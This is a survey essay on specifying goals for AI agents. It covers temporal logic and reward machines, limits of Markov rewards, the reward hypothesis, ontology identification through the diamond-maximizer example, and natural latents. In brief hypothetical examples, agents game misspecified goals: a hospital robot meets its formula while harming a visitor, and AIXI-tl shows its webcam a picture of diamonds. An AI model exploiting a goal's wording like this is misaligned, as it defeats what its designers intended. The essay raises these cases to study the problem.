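Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for conditions on histories. Its formulas are built from propositions, such as *ward* (the robot is in the ward) and *delivered* (the parcel is on the pharmacy counter), which are true or false at each step. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) combines propositions using "or", "not" and two temporal operators. "Next φ" (○φ) is true if φ is true at the next step. "φ until ψ" (φ U ψ) is true if ψ is true at some step and φ is true at every step before it. "Eventually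 φ" (◇φ) is short for true U φ, and "always φ" (□φ) is short for ¬◇¬φ.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □¬ward | The robot never enters the ward |
| ◇delivered | The parcel reaches the counter at some point |
| ¬ward U delivered | The parcel reaches the counter, and the robot stays out of the ward until then |
| □◇checked | The robot checks the drip again and again, without end |
| □(alarm → ◇nurse) | After every alarm, a nurse comes at some point |

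The delivery task then becomes

□¬ward ∧ ◇delivered.

The formula ¬ward U delivered would also be a reasonable translation, but it allows the robot to return through the ward after the delivery. The word "ever" in the English instruction favours the stricter version, although the person giving it might not have thought about the return trip.

Under an LTL goal, a policy's value is the probability that its history satisfies the formula, with no partial credit. If a porter accidentally pushes the robot into the ward, the history violates □¬ward whatever the robot does next. Every plan then has a success probability of zero, so the robot has no reason to leave the ward or deliver the parcel.

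#### Safety and liveness

A safety condition, such as □¬ward, rules out a bad event, so any history that breaks it does so at a definite step. A liveness condition, such as ◇delivered, requires a good event to happen eventually, and no finite stretch of history can break it, because the event might still come. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every condition on infinite histories combines a safety condition with a liveness condition.

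This distinction matters for an optimizing agent because a supervisor can see when the robot breaks a safety condition, but can never establish that it has failed to deliver the parcel "eventually". The robot also has no incentive to deliver sooner, since delivery next year satisfies ◇delivered as well as delivery today. A deadline solves both problems. "Delivered within 200 steps" is a safety condition, because any violation occurs by step 200.

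### From a formula to a reward machine

Most reinforcement learning algorithms need a reward at each step and can't use a formula directly. The reward function is usually Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. If the state records only where the robot and the parcel are, a Markov reward for delivery can't depend on whether the robot went through the ward earlier.

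A reward machine, introduced by Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues, adds the missing memory. It has a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a rule for moving between these states as the world changes, and a rule for the reward in each of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the machine's state stores enough history to make a history-dependent reward Markov. The learning algorithm treats the world state s and the machine state u as a single state (s, u).

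The delivery task needs three machine states. Each cell below gives the next machine state and the reward.

| Machine state | Robot in ward | Parcel delivered, robot not in ward | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: not yet delivered | u₂, 0 | u₁, 1 | u₀, 0 |
| u₁: delivered, ward never entered | u₂, 0 | u₁, 1 | u₁, 1 |
| u₂: ward entered | u₂, 0 | u₂, 0 | u₂, 0 |

After a correct delivery, the machine outputs a reward of 1 at every step for as long as the robot stays out of the ward. The average reward per step over an endless history is therefore 1 if the history satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximizes the expected long-run average also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. Alur and colleagues build separate machines of this kind for "always" and "eventually" conditions, and this one combines the two.

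#### Where the translation fails

Most algorithms maximize a discounted sum of rewards instead of a long-run average, and discounting can make the translation fail. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the robot has two routes. The short route takes 20 steps, with a 10% chance that the robot ends up in the ward. The long route takes 40 steps and always succeeds. An endless reward of 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100 when it begins. At the start, the short route is worth about 0.9 × 0.99^20 × 100 = 73.6 and the long route about 0.99^40 × 100 = 66.9. The agent takes the short route, although the long one is more likely to satisfy the formula.

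A discount of 0.999 would reverse the choice, but a longer safe route would bring the problem back. Alur and colleagues prove that no choice of rewards avoids this in general. Their example has four states and two actions, and the goal is to reach a certain state eventually. For every discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, some transition probabilities make the agent prefer the wrong policy. The proof uses the same trade-off between a quick action that may fail and a slow one that is certain to succeed.

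The long-run average has its own problems. It ignores any finite delay, and it also fails for □◇checked. Compare a robot that checks the drip once a month for ever with one that checks it every minute but has a tiny chance of breaking down permanently at the start. Only the monthly robot is certain to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues prove that any single reward machine that reads only the propositions will give the more frequent checker a higher long-run average reward in some environment of this kind. They leave open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could do better. Most patients would also prefer the more frequent checker, since "again and again" is a poor description of how often someone should check a drip.

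Rewards can also express degrees of success, which a true-or-false formula can't. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives an example from Office World, a small test environment, in which the agent must complete sub-tasks in a fixed order and receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 as it reaches them. Ordinary reward machines give a fixed number in each situation, so they can't represent rewards that vary at random, but the stochastic reward machines of 2025 can.

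### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a numerical reward. If this reward hypothesis is true, a designer can in principle write any goal as a reward function.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Rewards get their meaning from how they rank different ways of behaving. A reward function therefore expresses a goal if it ranks behaviour as the designer would.

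Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, define three forms that a task might take:

- A set of acceptable policies. Every policy in the set should have a higher value than every policy outside it.
- A partial ordering of policies, which might rank some as excellent, some as tolerable and some as bad, and leave others unranked.
- A partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. The designer might prefer the agent to reach the goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point within 20.

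They prove that for each form there is a task and an environment for which no Markov reward function works.

#### Two states and two actions

One example is enough for all three forms. The environment has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. For instance, a hospital robot gives a patient one tablet every morning and one every evening, each from bottle 1 or bottle 2. The patient needs one tablet from each bottle per day, in either order.

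Let m₁ be the total discounted reward for always using bottle 1 in the morning, and define m₂, e₁ and e₂ in the same way for the other choices, with e for evening. The four policies then have these values:

- Acceptable: V(1,2) = m₁ + e₂ and V(2,1) = m₂ + e₁
- Unacceptable: V(1,1) = m₁ + e₁ and V(2,2) = m₂ + e₂

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to m₁ + m₂ + e₁ + e₂, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. No choice of rewards can therefore make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones. The right tablet in the evening depends on which tablet was chosen in the morning, and a Markov reward can't depend on that earlier choice.

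The hospital could choose bottle 1 for mornings and bottle 2 for evenings. Any policy like this, which prescribes one action for each state, is optimal under a reward of 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that the reward hypothesis is trivially true if a task is just one such policy. But the designer then has to know the right action in every state, which the agent was supposed to work out.

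A reward that expresses a task can also add preferences that the designer doesn't have. Suppose the only bad policy is to use bottle 2 twice a day. Any reward that values the three acceptable policies equally gives the bad one the same value. A reward of 1 for each tablet from bottle 1 ranks all three above the bad one, but it also makes the robot use bottle 1 every time. The hospital didn't care which of the three the robot followed.

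#### A test for expressibility

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies it works as follows:

1. For each acceptable policy, it calculates ρ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The policy's value is Σ R(s, a) ρ(s, a), which is linear in the unknown rewards R.
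2. It does the same for the neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
3. It looks for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same value and every neighbour a value lower by at least ε, with ε as large as possible. Standard linear programming methods solve this kind of problem quickly.
4. If ε is above zero, it returns the rewards. Otherwise no Markov reward function expresses the task.

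The algorithm can ignore all other unacceptable policies, because an agent could improve any of them one state at a time until it reached an optimal policy, and it would have to pass through a neighbour on the way.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so it remains manageable as the problem grows. If the designer may use only a limited set of reward values, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. The algorithm needs the exact transition probabilities and a list of acceptable policies. That list could be too long to write out, since an environment with 100 states and 3 actions has 3^100 deterministic policies, or about 5 × 10^47.

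Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. Their standard environment had a discount of 0.95 and four states with three actions each, which gives 81 deterministic policies. For each data point they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, and they varied six features of the task or environment. In nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward function, and such tasks became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The tablet example is therefore not a rare exception, but the experiment doesn't measure how often people's actual goals are inexpressible, because a random set of policies rarely corresponds to anything a person would want.

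In another experiment, an agent learned to cross a 4-by-3 grid with a goal square and a fire, where 35% of its moves slipped sideways. The usual reward is +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The algorithm designed rewards for two extremely cautious policies, which never steer towards the fire and rely on slipping to get past it. Over 50 runs, agents with these rewards quickly learned one of the cautious policies, while agents with the usual reward ended slightly short of matching one. The designed rewards had an advantage because they contained a lot of information about the right moves.

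### Five conditions on preferences

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies the assumptions that make the hypothesis true. It represents a goal as a preference between prospects, which are sets of possible histories with a probability for each history. Four of its axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new.

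| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Finding justice and mercy impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Combining A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better | A limit on the average risk |
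| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Absolute priority for preventing deaths |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step t to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 | One tablet a day from each bottle |

Preferences satisfy all five if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ reproduce them, with

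u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where t·h is the history h with step t added at the front. Both r and γ may depend on the step.

Temporal γ-indifference is the easiest axiom to reject, since ordinary goals violate it without seeming irrational. The axiom allows an earlier step to shrink the difference between two continuations but not to reverse their order. The tablet example violates it because bottle 2 is the better choice for the evening if bottle 1 was chosen in the morning, but the worse choice if bottle 2 was.

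This axiom is also easy to do without. The other four guarantee a utility function u over histories, and a designer can define the reward for step t after history h as u(h·t) − u(h), the change in utility from that step. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. The reward hypothesis is then true but hardly informative, because writing the reward function requires the full utility function and a complete memory of the past.

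Rejecting independence is a more serious step. Suppose a hospital wants to treat as many patients as possible while keeping the probability of a serious error at or below 1%. Plan A treats 10 patients with no risk. Plan B treats 20 with a 1.5% risk, so the hospital prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the chosen plan goes ahead or nobody is treated. Plan B's risk falls to 0.75% and it treats 10 patients on average, against 5 for plan A, so the hospital now prefers B. The coin toss doesn't change what happens if the plan goes ahead, so this reversal is a good reason to doubt that the 1% limit captures what the hospital cares about. A hospital might still want such a limit because it is easy to check.

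Continuity fails when one aim has absolute priority. If no improvement in lunch justifies any risk of a patient's death, an ordinary lunch is better than any gamble between a good lunch and the death, however small the risk. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that preferences of this type correspond to a list of rewards in order of priority, where a lower reward matters only if the higher ones are tied. They give a condition under which the agent needs two numbers instead of one. They also show that optimal policies keep many convenient properties of ordinary reinforcement learning that are lost if the designer uses constraints instead. However, exact ties are rare in the real world. Almost every action slightly changes somebody's risk of death, so the quality of lunch would hardly ever affect the agent's choice.

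### Trade-offs, risk and possibility

Bowling and colleagues' axioms cover all goals, which makes them hard to apply to a particular one. Skalse and Abate prove more specific results about three common kinds of task. They treat a task as a ranking of all policies, because an agent in a complex environment will rarely find the best policy and needs to rank the others correctly.

#### Several objectives

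Suppose a hospital judges plans by how well the worse-off of two wards does. Plan A gives ward 1 a value of 10 and ward 2 a value of 0, plan B does the reverse, and plan C gives each ward 4. The hospital ranks C above A and B because the worse-off ward gets 4 under C and 0 under the other two.

A designer might combine the wards' rewards with positive weights w₁ and w₂. Plan C then scores 4(w₁ + w₂), which is at most 8 times the larger weight. The better of plans A and B scores 10 times the larger weight, so it always beats C.

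Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of them. This excludes the worst-off rule, strict priorities and minimum thresholds, except in degenerate cases, such as when one ward is never better off than the other. The theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which shows that under certain conditions a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

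#### Risk

An agent that maximizes expected reward prefers a 50% chance of a reward of 11 to a certain reward of 5, because the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Many people would take the certain 5. Economists represent this caution by applying a function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root, to the reward. The certain option then scores √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble scores 0.5 × √11 ≈ 1.66.

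Skalse and Abate prove that a designer can't build this caution into the rewards when γ is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. If two Markov reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then one return is a rescaled version of the other, G₁ = b·G₂ + a with b > 0, so both give the agent the same attitude to gambles. The square root would make a second gain of 5 worth less than the first, but a Markov reward can't depend on what the agent has already received.

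The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that can't occur in a given environment. If the agent never returns to a state and receives its whole reward at the end, the designer can apply the square root to that final reward. This requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same rewards may produce different behaviour in another environment.

#### What the agent could do

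Skalse and Abate call a task "modal" if it depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which the agent can satisfy without ever returning.

Some tasks depend on what is possible in the environment, such as avoiding states from which there is no way back. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward function expresses such a task in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. Suppose two hospitals have the same floor plan, but in one of them the storeroom door locks behind the robot. Entering the storeroom should carry a penalty only in that hospital, but a reward that depends only on the robot's state and action has to be the same in both. For any single known environment, a designer can list the states from which there is no way back and penalize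 each one.

LTL can't express the instruction either, since each of its formulas describes only one history. A related language, computation tree logic (CTL), can also describe the histories that might have happened. In CTL the instruction is AG EF start, which means that at every point of every possible history, some continuation leads back to the start.

The impact measures of Krakovna and colleagues and of Turner and colleagues are also modal, because they depend on which states or rewards the agent can still reach. An agent therefore has to calculate them from a model of its environment, and a designer can't replace them with a fixed list of penalties that works in every environment.

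### Two ways to repair the gaps

One fix is to enlarge the state to include the relevant history. If the state records which bottle the robot used in the morning, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the evening's bottle is different. The reward is Markov again, and it expresses the task exactly. For a cautious agent, the state can include a running total of the reward so far. Without discounting, the designer then gives a reward equal to the increase in the square root of that total, which is 2.24 for a first gain of 5 and only 0.93 for a second. Abel and Ho mention recent work by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025), whose agents track such a "stock" and can pursue goals like keeping a total within a certain range.

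Adding memory gives the agent a larger problem to learn. Each yes-or-no fact that it has to remember doubles the number of states, so 20 such facts multiply the number by about a million. A reward machine limits this growth by recording only what the task needs, but somebody has to know what that is. More memory doesn't solve every problem, either. Alur and colleagues' result about discounting applies even to rewards that depend on the whole history, and a robot can't tell from a record of the past whether an unfamiliar door will lock behind it.

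The other repair is to give the agent something richer than a single reward. Algorithms already exist for strict priorities, constraints and caution about risk. For modal tasks, Skalse and Abate suggest having the agent learn a separate value function V for getting back to the start. The agent would then multiply its task reward by tanh(V), which is zero when it can't get back and approaches 1 as V grows. They only outline this method and haven't tested it. Abel and Ho cite a proposal by Davidson and colleagues (2025) to represent goals as short programs that produce rewards.

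These results count against the reward hypothesis if rewards have to be Markov and the designer can't change how the state is defined. They are much weaker evidence that some goals can't be described formally. Skalse and Abate, Bowling and colleagues, and the others all write down their counterexamples exactly, and a designer who knows precisely what to ask for can usually find a formal language that expresses it.

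Knowing what to ask for is the harder part for a hospital. □¬ward ∧ ◇delivered is exact, but a robot can still satisfy it if it waits outside while the parcel goes through the isolation ward on a trolley, or if it knocks down a visitor in the courtyard. "Cure the patient" is even easier to write, as ◇cured. Both formulas depend on a labelling function, which Alur and colleagues assume is given. It takes any state of the world and returns the propositions that are true in it. In a gridworld, a programmer can write the rule for *ward* in one line, as a list of squares, but nobody has such a rule for *cured*.

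## Tying the words of a definition to the agent's model of the world

The formula ◇cured is only a string of symbols until something connects the word "cured" to patients. A planning agent compares the futures that its world model predicts, so a labelling function has to identify the predicted futures in which the patient is well. The designer may not know how the model describes a patient, and the description may change as the agent learns. The objects and properties that a model uses to describe the world are called its ontology. Ontology identification is the problem of keeping a goal tied to the same things in the world even when the designer doesn't know the agent's ontology or the ontology changes.

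"Cured" is also vague, so when an agent gets it wrong, it is hard to tell whether the vagueness or the missing connection caused the error. Researchers have therefore studied the problem with a goal that seems exact.

### The diamond maximizer

The example comes from Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an article in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment. The task is to describe a program that would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that have covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The utility of a whole history of the universe h is then

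U(h) = Σᵢ (time that carbon atom i spends bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms).

Nobody would want this agent to exist, because it would turn people into diamond too. The example tests whether designers can direct an agent at something they can define, so it leaves other problems out. In its simplest version, the program has unlimited computing power, runs on a computer that nothing in the world can damage, and meets no other agents like itself. Arbital also assumes that the definition gives high scores only to things people would recognize as diamond.

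Two difficulties remain, which Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* calls unknown substrate and unknown representation:

- **Unknown substrate.** The designers may not know what the world is made of. They can define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but quarks may consist of something else.
- **Unknown representation.** The designers may know exactly what diamonds are, but not how to find them inside the agent's model.

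AlphaGo has neither difficulty, because the rules of Go define what a stone is and the programmers chose how to store it. MuZero has the second difficulty, because nobody knows which numbers in its hidden state represent black stones.

### Why no rule finds diamonds inside AIXI

AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It receives sensor readings and rewards, and it sends out actions. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that might be producing what it receives. Roughly, it works like this:

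1. It gives each program a starting weight of 2^(−length), so each extra bit halves the weight.
2. It discards every program that has made a wrong prediction.
3. It uses the remaining programs, in proportion to their weights, to predict the results of its possible actions, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

A finite version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs that are shorter than l bits and run in less than time t.

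A designer who wants AIXI-tl to maximize diamonds instead of reward needs a function that takes any program the agent might use to model the world and returns the amount of diamond in the world that program describes. The designer knows what each program's output means, because the output has to match the readings from the agent's webcam. But nothing restricts how a program arrives at its output. One program might simulate every atom in the room, and another might make the same predictions from a few shortcuts. Arbital gives a more extreme case, in which the program simulates a distant universe whose inhabitants work out the next webcam reading. To find diamonds there, the function would have to locate these inhabitants and decode their thoughts, which would work only if they had thought about diamonds.

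A function that finds diamonds in one program will therefore fail on another, and no general rule works for all of them. The designer can only give AIXI-tl a goal about its own sensor readings, such as seeing pictures of diamonds, and the agent could satisfy that goal by putting a picture in front of its webcam.

### An agent that believes only in atoms

The designer could avoid the unknown representation by choosing one in advance. Arbital imagines programmers who know about atoms but not about what is inside them. They build an agent, AIXI-atomic, whose every hypothesis is a universe of classical atoms. Each atom has a type, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers can now write

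Diamond(w) = the number of type-6 atoms in w whose list contains exactly four atoms, all of type 6.

This function works on every future the agent considers. If the universe really consisted of classical atoms, AIXI-atomic would make diamonds.

The real universe follows quantum mechanics, and the agent eventually sees experimental results that show this. None of its hypotheses describes a quantum universe directly. The simplest one that fits the data is that a huge computer, built from classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside this imagined computer. It isn't obvious what it would do, but it would have no reason to make diamonds in our universe.

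Allowing quantum hypotheses doesn't help if the utility function stays the same. Suppose the agent gives quantum universes a probability of 0.999999 and atomic universes the remaining 0.000001. The function finds no type-6 atoms in a quantum universe, so it returns 0 there whatever the agent does. The expected utility of an action a is

0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × (expected diamond after a, if the universe is atomic).

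Only the second term depends on the action, so the agent bases every decision on a possibility that it considers almost certainly false.

Designers today know about quantum mechanics and wouldn't make this particular mistake. But physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and they may have more to discover. A change in the agent's model could also cause trouble long before anyone discovers new physics. A practical agent can't track every atom, so it would describe an aeroplane by its wings when it calculates lift and by its atoms when it studies corrosion. If it found it more efficient to describe a crystal another way, perhaps as one repeating pattern, a function that counts entries in a list of atoms would stop working.

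### Carbon-14 and the meaning of "carbon"

A sensible agent that learned nuclear physics would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding. It can require a decision about values, as carbon-14 shows.

Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight neutrons. It forms the same bonds and can form the same crystal, but it is heavier and radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The old goal, which counts type-6 atoms, doesn't distinguish carbon-14 from ordinary carbon. The agent can learn every physical fact about carbon-14 without learning whether to count it. Carbon-14 should probably count if the designers wanted hard, clear crystals, but it shouldn't if they wanted crystals that last forever. Arbital's definition includes carbon-14 by allowing "any number of neutrons",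 but only someone who knew about neutrons could have written those words.

Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People formed the category "person" by dealing with whole human minds. Once they know which abilities and brain regions make up such a mind, they have to decide whether an animal with only some of them counts as a person.

The hospital's planner would face the same problem. Suppose its goal defines a cure as the absence of tumours, and it later adopts a model that follows individual cells. Many patients without a tumour might still have a few dormant cancer cells. If these count as disease, the planner has a reason to prescribe more chemotherapy. If they don't, it will accept some relapses. The hospital can learn from better biology how likely each harm is, but it still has to decide how to weigh them.

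The agent could ask its programmers, but then its goal has to specify who the programmers are. If the definition describes them as things made of classical atoms, the agent won't find them in a quantum universe either. In the comments on Arbital's article, one critic replies that an agent could learn what a programmer is from its perceptions, and that the same learning process would keep the word referring to programmers when the agent's model of physics changed. The same critic considers hand-written models of the world a dead end even for diamonds, and thinks the example's apparent simplicity tempts people to try them. This is a good objection to AIXI-atomic, but designers who rely on a learned concept would need some reason to expect it to apply correctly in situations unlike those where the agent learned it.

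### A map from the new model to the old

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal is no longer well defined in the new one. The agent could translate its goal into the new model automatically. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) was probably the first formal attempt at this.

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The designers have defined a utility U₀ for every state of the old model. The agent needs a map φ that takes a state of the new model and gives each old state a probability. The utility of a new state s is then

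U₁(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) U₀(o),

where the sum runs over the old states o.

The map has to come from how the models behave, because the names of the states mean nothing to the agent. De Blanc therefore requires that each model can stand in for the other. The agent starts with a new state, translates it into the old model with φ, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back with a second map, ψ. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings. The agent chooses φ and ψ to minimize the total mismatch:

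Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), summed over the columns of the matrices. It measures how badly the probabilities q predict events whose true probabilities are p. It is zero if p and q are equal and infinite if q assigns zero probability to something that can happen.

#### The long corridor

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

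A simple search program tried to minimize the mismatch from ten random starting points. The second column below shows the best map it found, and the last column shows that map applied to a different goal, standing on the third of the four old squares.

| New square | Old square, according to φ | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
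| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, each about half | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the new right end, as most people would expect. The sensors make this case easy because only old square 4 produces the reading "right end", so a map that sent new square 5 anywhere else would have an infinite mismatch. With the other goal, the agent stops at new square 4 and gives the middle square half the full score. This is reasonable, but the designers might have cared about something else, such as distance from the left wall.

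De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also needs a complete list of states for both models, and the same sensors and actions in each. Even if researchers overcame these limits, the map would rely only on similar behaviour. It would probably classify carbon-14 as carbon because the two bond in the same way, and the designers might never learn that they had a choice about how to classify it.

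### Concepts that survive translation

De Blanc's agent has to build a new translation whenever its model changes. A designer would prefer to write the goal with concepts that any good model must contain. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out which concepts have this property.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and make exactly the same predictions about them. Each explains the observations with latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses but doesn't observe directly. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

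- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Each part is enough to work out Λ by itself: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

For example, suppose two laboratories test a patient's blood, and each report contains the patient's blood group and a random serial number. The blood group is natural because either report reveals it and, once it is known, one report doesn't help predict the other. Bob may never have heard of blood groups and might use the patient's complete genome as the latent that explains the reports. If the genome determines the blood group, Bob's latent satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because neither report reveals the whole genome. Anyone who knew the genome could still calculate the blood group from it.

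The translatability theorem generalizes the example. If Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of his if and only if hers is natural.

To prove this, suppose Alice's latent is natural, so it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Once Bob's latent is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Bob's latent therefore fixes the value of Alice's. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's paper, proves this direction with information theory instead of their graphical models.

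In the other direction, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, because each always satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it has to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Temperature is a more physical example. Any small region of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one region is almost no help in predicting their motion in a distant one. Diamond may be similar. Two pieces of the same stone have the same crystal structure, and once that structure is known, little else about one piece helps to predict the other. If so, a model that accounts for the resemblance must contain information about the structure, even if it has no word for carbon.

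Two parts of the world have an exact natural latent only if some quantity can be calculated from either part and accounts for everything they have in common. "Cured" may not qualify, since a scan and a blood test can both be clear in a patient who is still ill. The theorem also gives no way to locate the information in Bob's model or extract it.

#### When the conditions hold only approximately

In practice the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in mediation, ε_med, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The error in redundancy, ε_red, is the uncertainty about the latent, in bits, that remains once one part is known. If Alice's latent is nearly redundant and Bob's nearly mediates, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

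They illustrate this with a biased coin. Someone flips it 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Before the first flip, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, since the two batches are independent given the bias. The majority result of the first batch is nearly redundant because the second batch usually has the same majority. Given the second batch, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about the first majority, mostly from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, the bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

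The guarantee can fail if the agents' predictions differ slightly. Wentworth and Lorell describe such a case in an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. A communication channel receives a million random bits and outputs a million. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, but assigns probability 2^(−50) to it being unrelated noise. Bob is almost certain that the output is noise and assigns probability 2^(−50) to it being a copy. Their predictions diverge by about 50 bits, which is tiny for a system of this size, but Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message and Bob's is empty.

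Some commenters think this is how concepts should behave, because one decisive experiment can change how scientists describe a whole field. They also doubt that people and AI systems with similar experience would differ in this way. Wentworth and Lorell found a way to construct latents that vary less, but their bound on the difference gets worse as the number of observed variables grows.

A looser definition doesn't require either part of the world to fix the latent exactly. In a post about *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever an approximate latent of this looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind exists too. They withdrew it after finding a fatal flaw, and have since announced a new proof. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that only one to ten researchers work full-time in the whole field.

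### Finding gliders

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, looks for a concept in a model by asking why the model makes certain predictions. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates the method in the Game of Life, John Conway's simulation on an infinite grid of cells. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps.

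Some imaginary scientists know none of this. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this pattern on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. They guess that something travels from A to B and call it a "glider". Then they train a model to predict the sensor readings. Suppose the model fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and simulates the game.

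The scientists want a detector that can tell whether a real glider caused a particular A–B pattern, even though nobody has told them what a glider looks like. ARC's method has three steps:

1. Find an argument for why the model produces so many A–B patterns. Treating all cells as independent doesn't explain them. A better argument is that the five cells of a glider appear by chance, with a probability of about 0.004% per cell, and that usually nothing gets in their way.
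2. For a new A–B pattern, check whether these events happened in the model.
3. Search for any other argument that explains at least 99.9% of the correlation in the training data but doesn't cover the new case. If there is one, flag the case as possibly not a glider.

Suppose gliders cause 99.99% of the correlation and a different pattern, called an acorn, causes the rest. An argument that leaves out acorns still passes the 99.9% threshold, so the detector flags every acorn.

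The detector also flags some real gliders, such as those from a glider gun, a larger pattern that emits one glider after another. The argument doesn't cover these gliders because they didn't appear by chance at the start. ARC would like to define a glider as the latest common cause of both sensor readings, which would make its origin irrelevant, but isn't sure this can work.

The search in the third step could flag every new case, because each has some rare feature, such as an unusual combination of live cells far away. Someone could split the argument into one version for grids with that feature and another for grids without it. The second version explains nearly all the training data but not the new case. ARC hopes to exclude such splits by allowing only parts of a single original argument that never mentions the feature.

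ARC also describes how the method should classify strawberries. Its scientists would define a strawberry as the usual cause of a certain combination of shape, colour, seeds and flavour.

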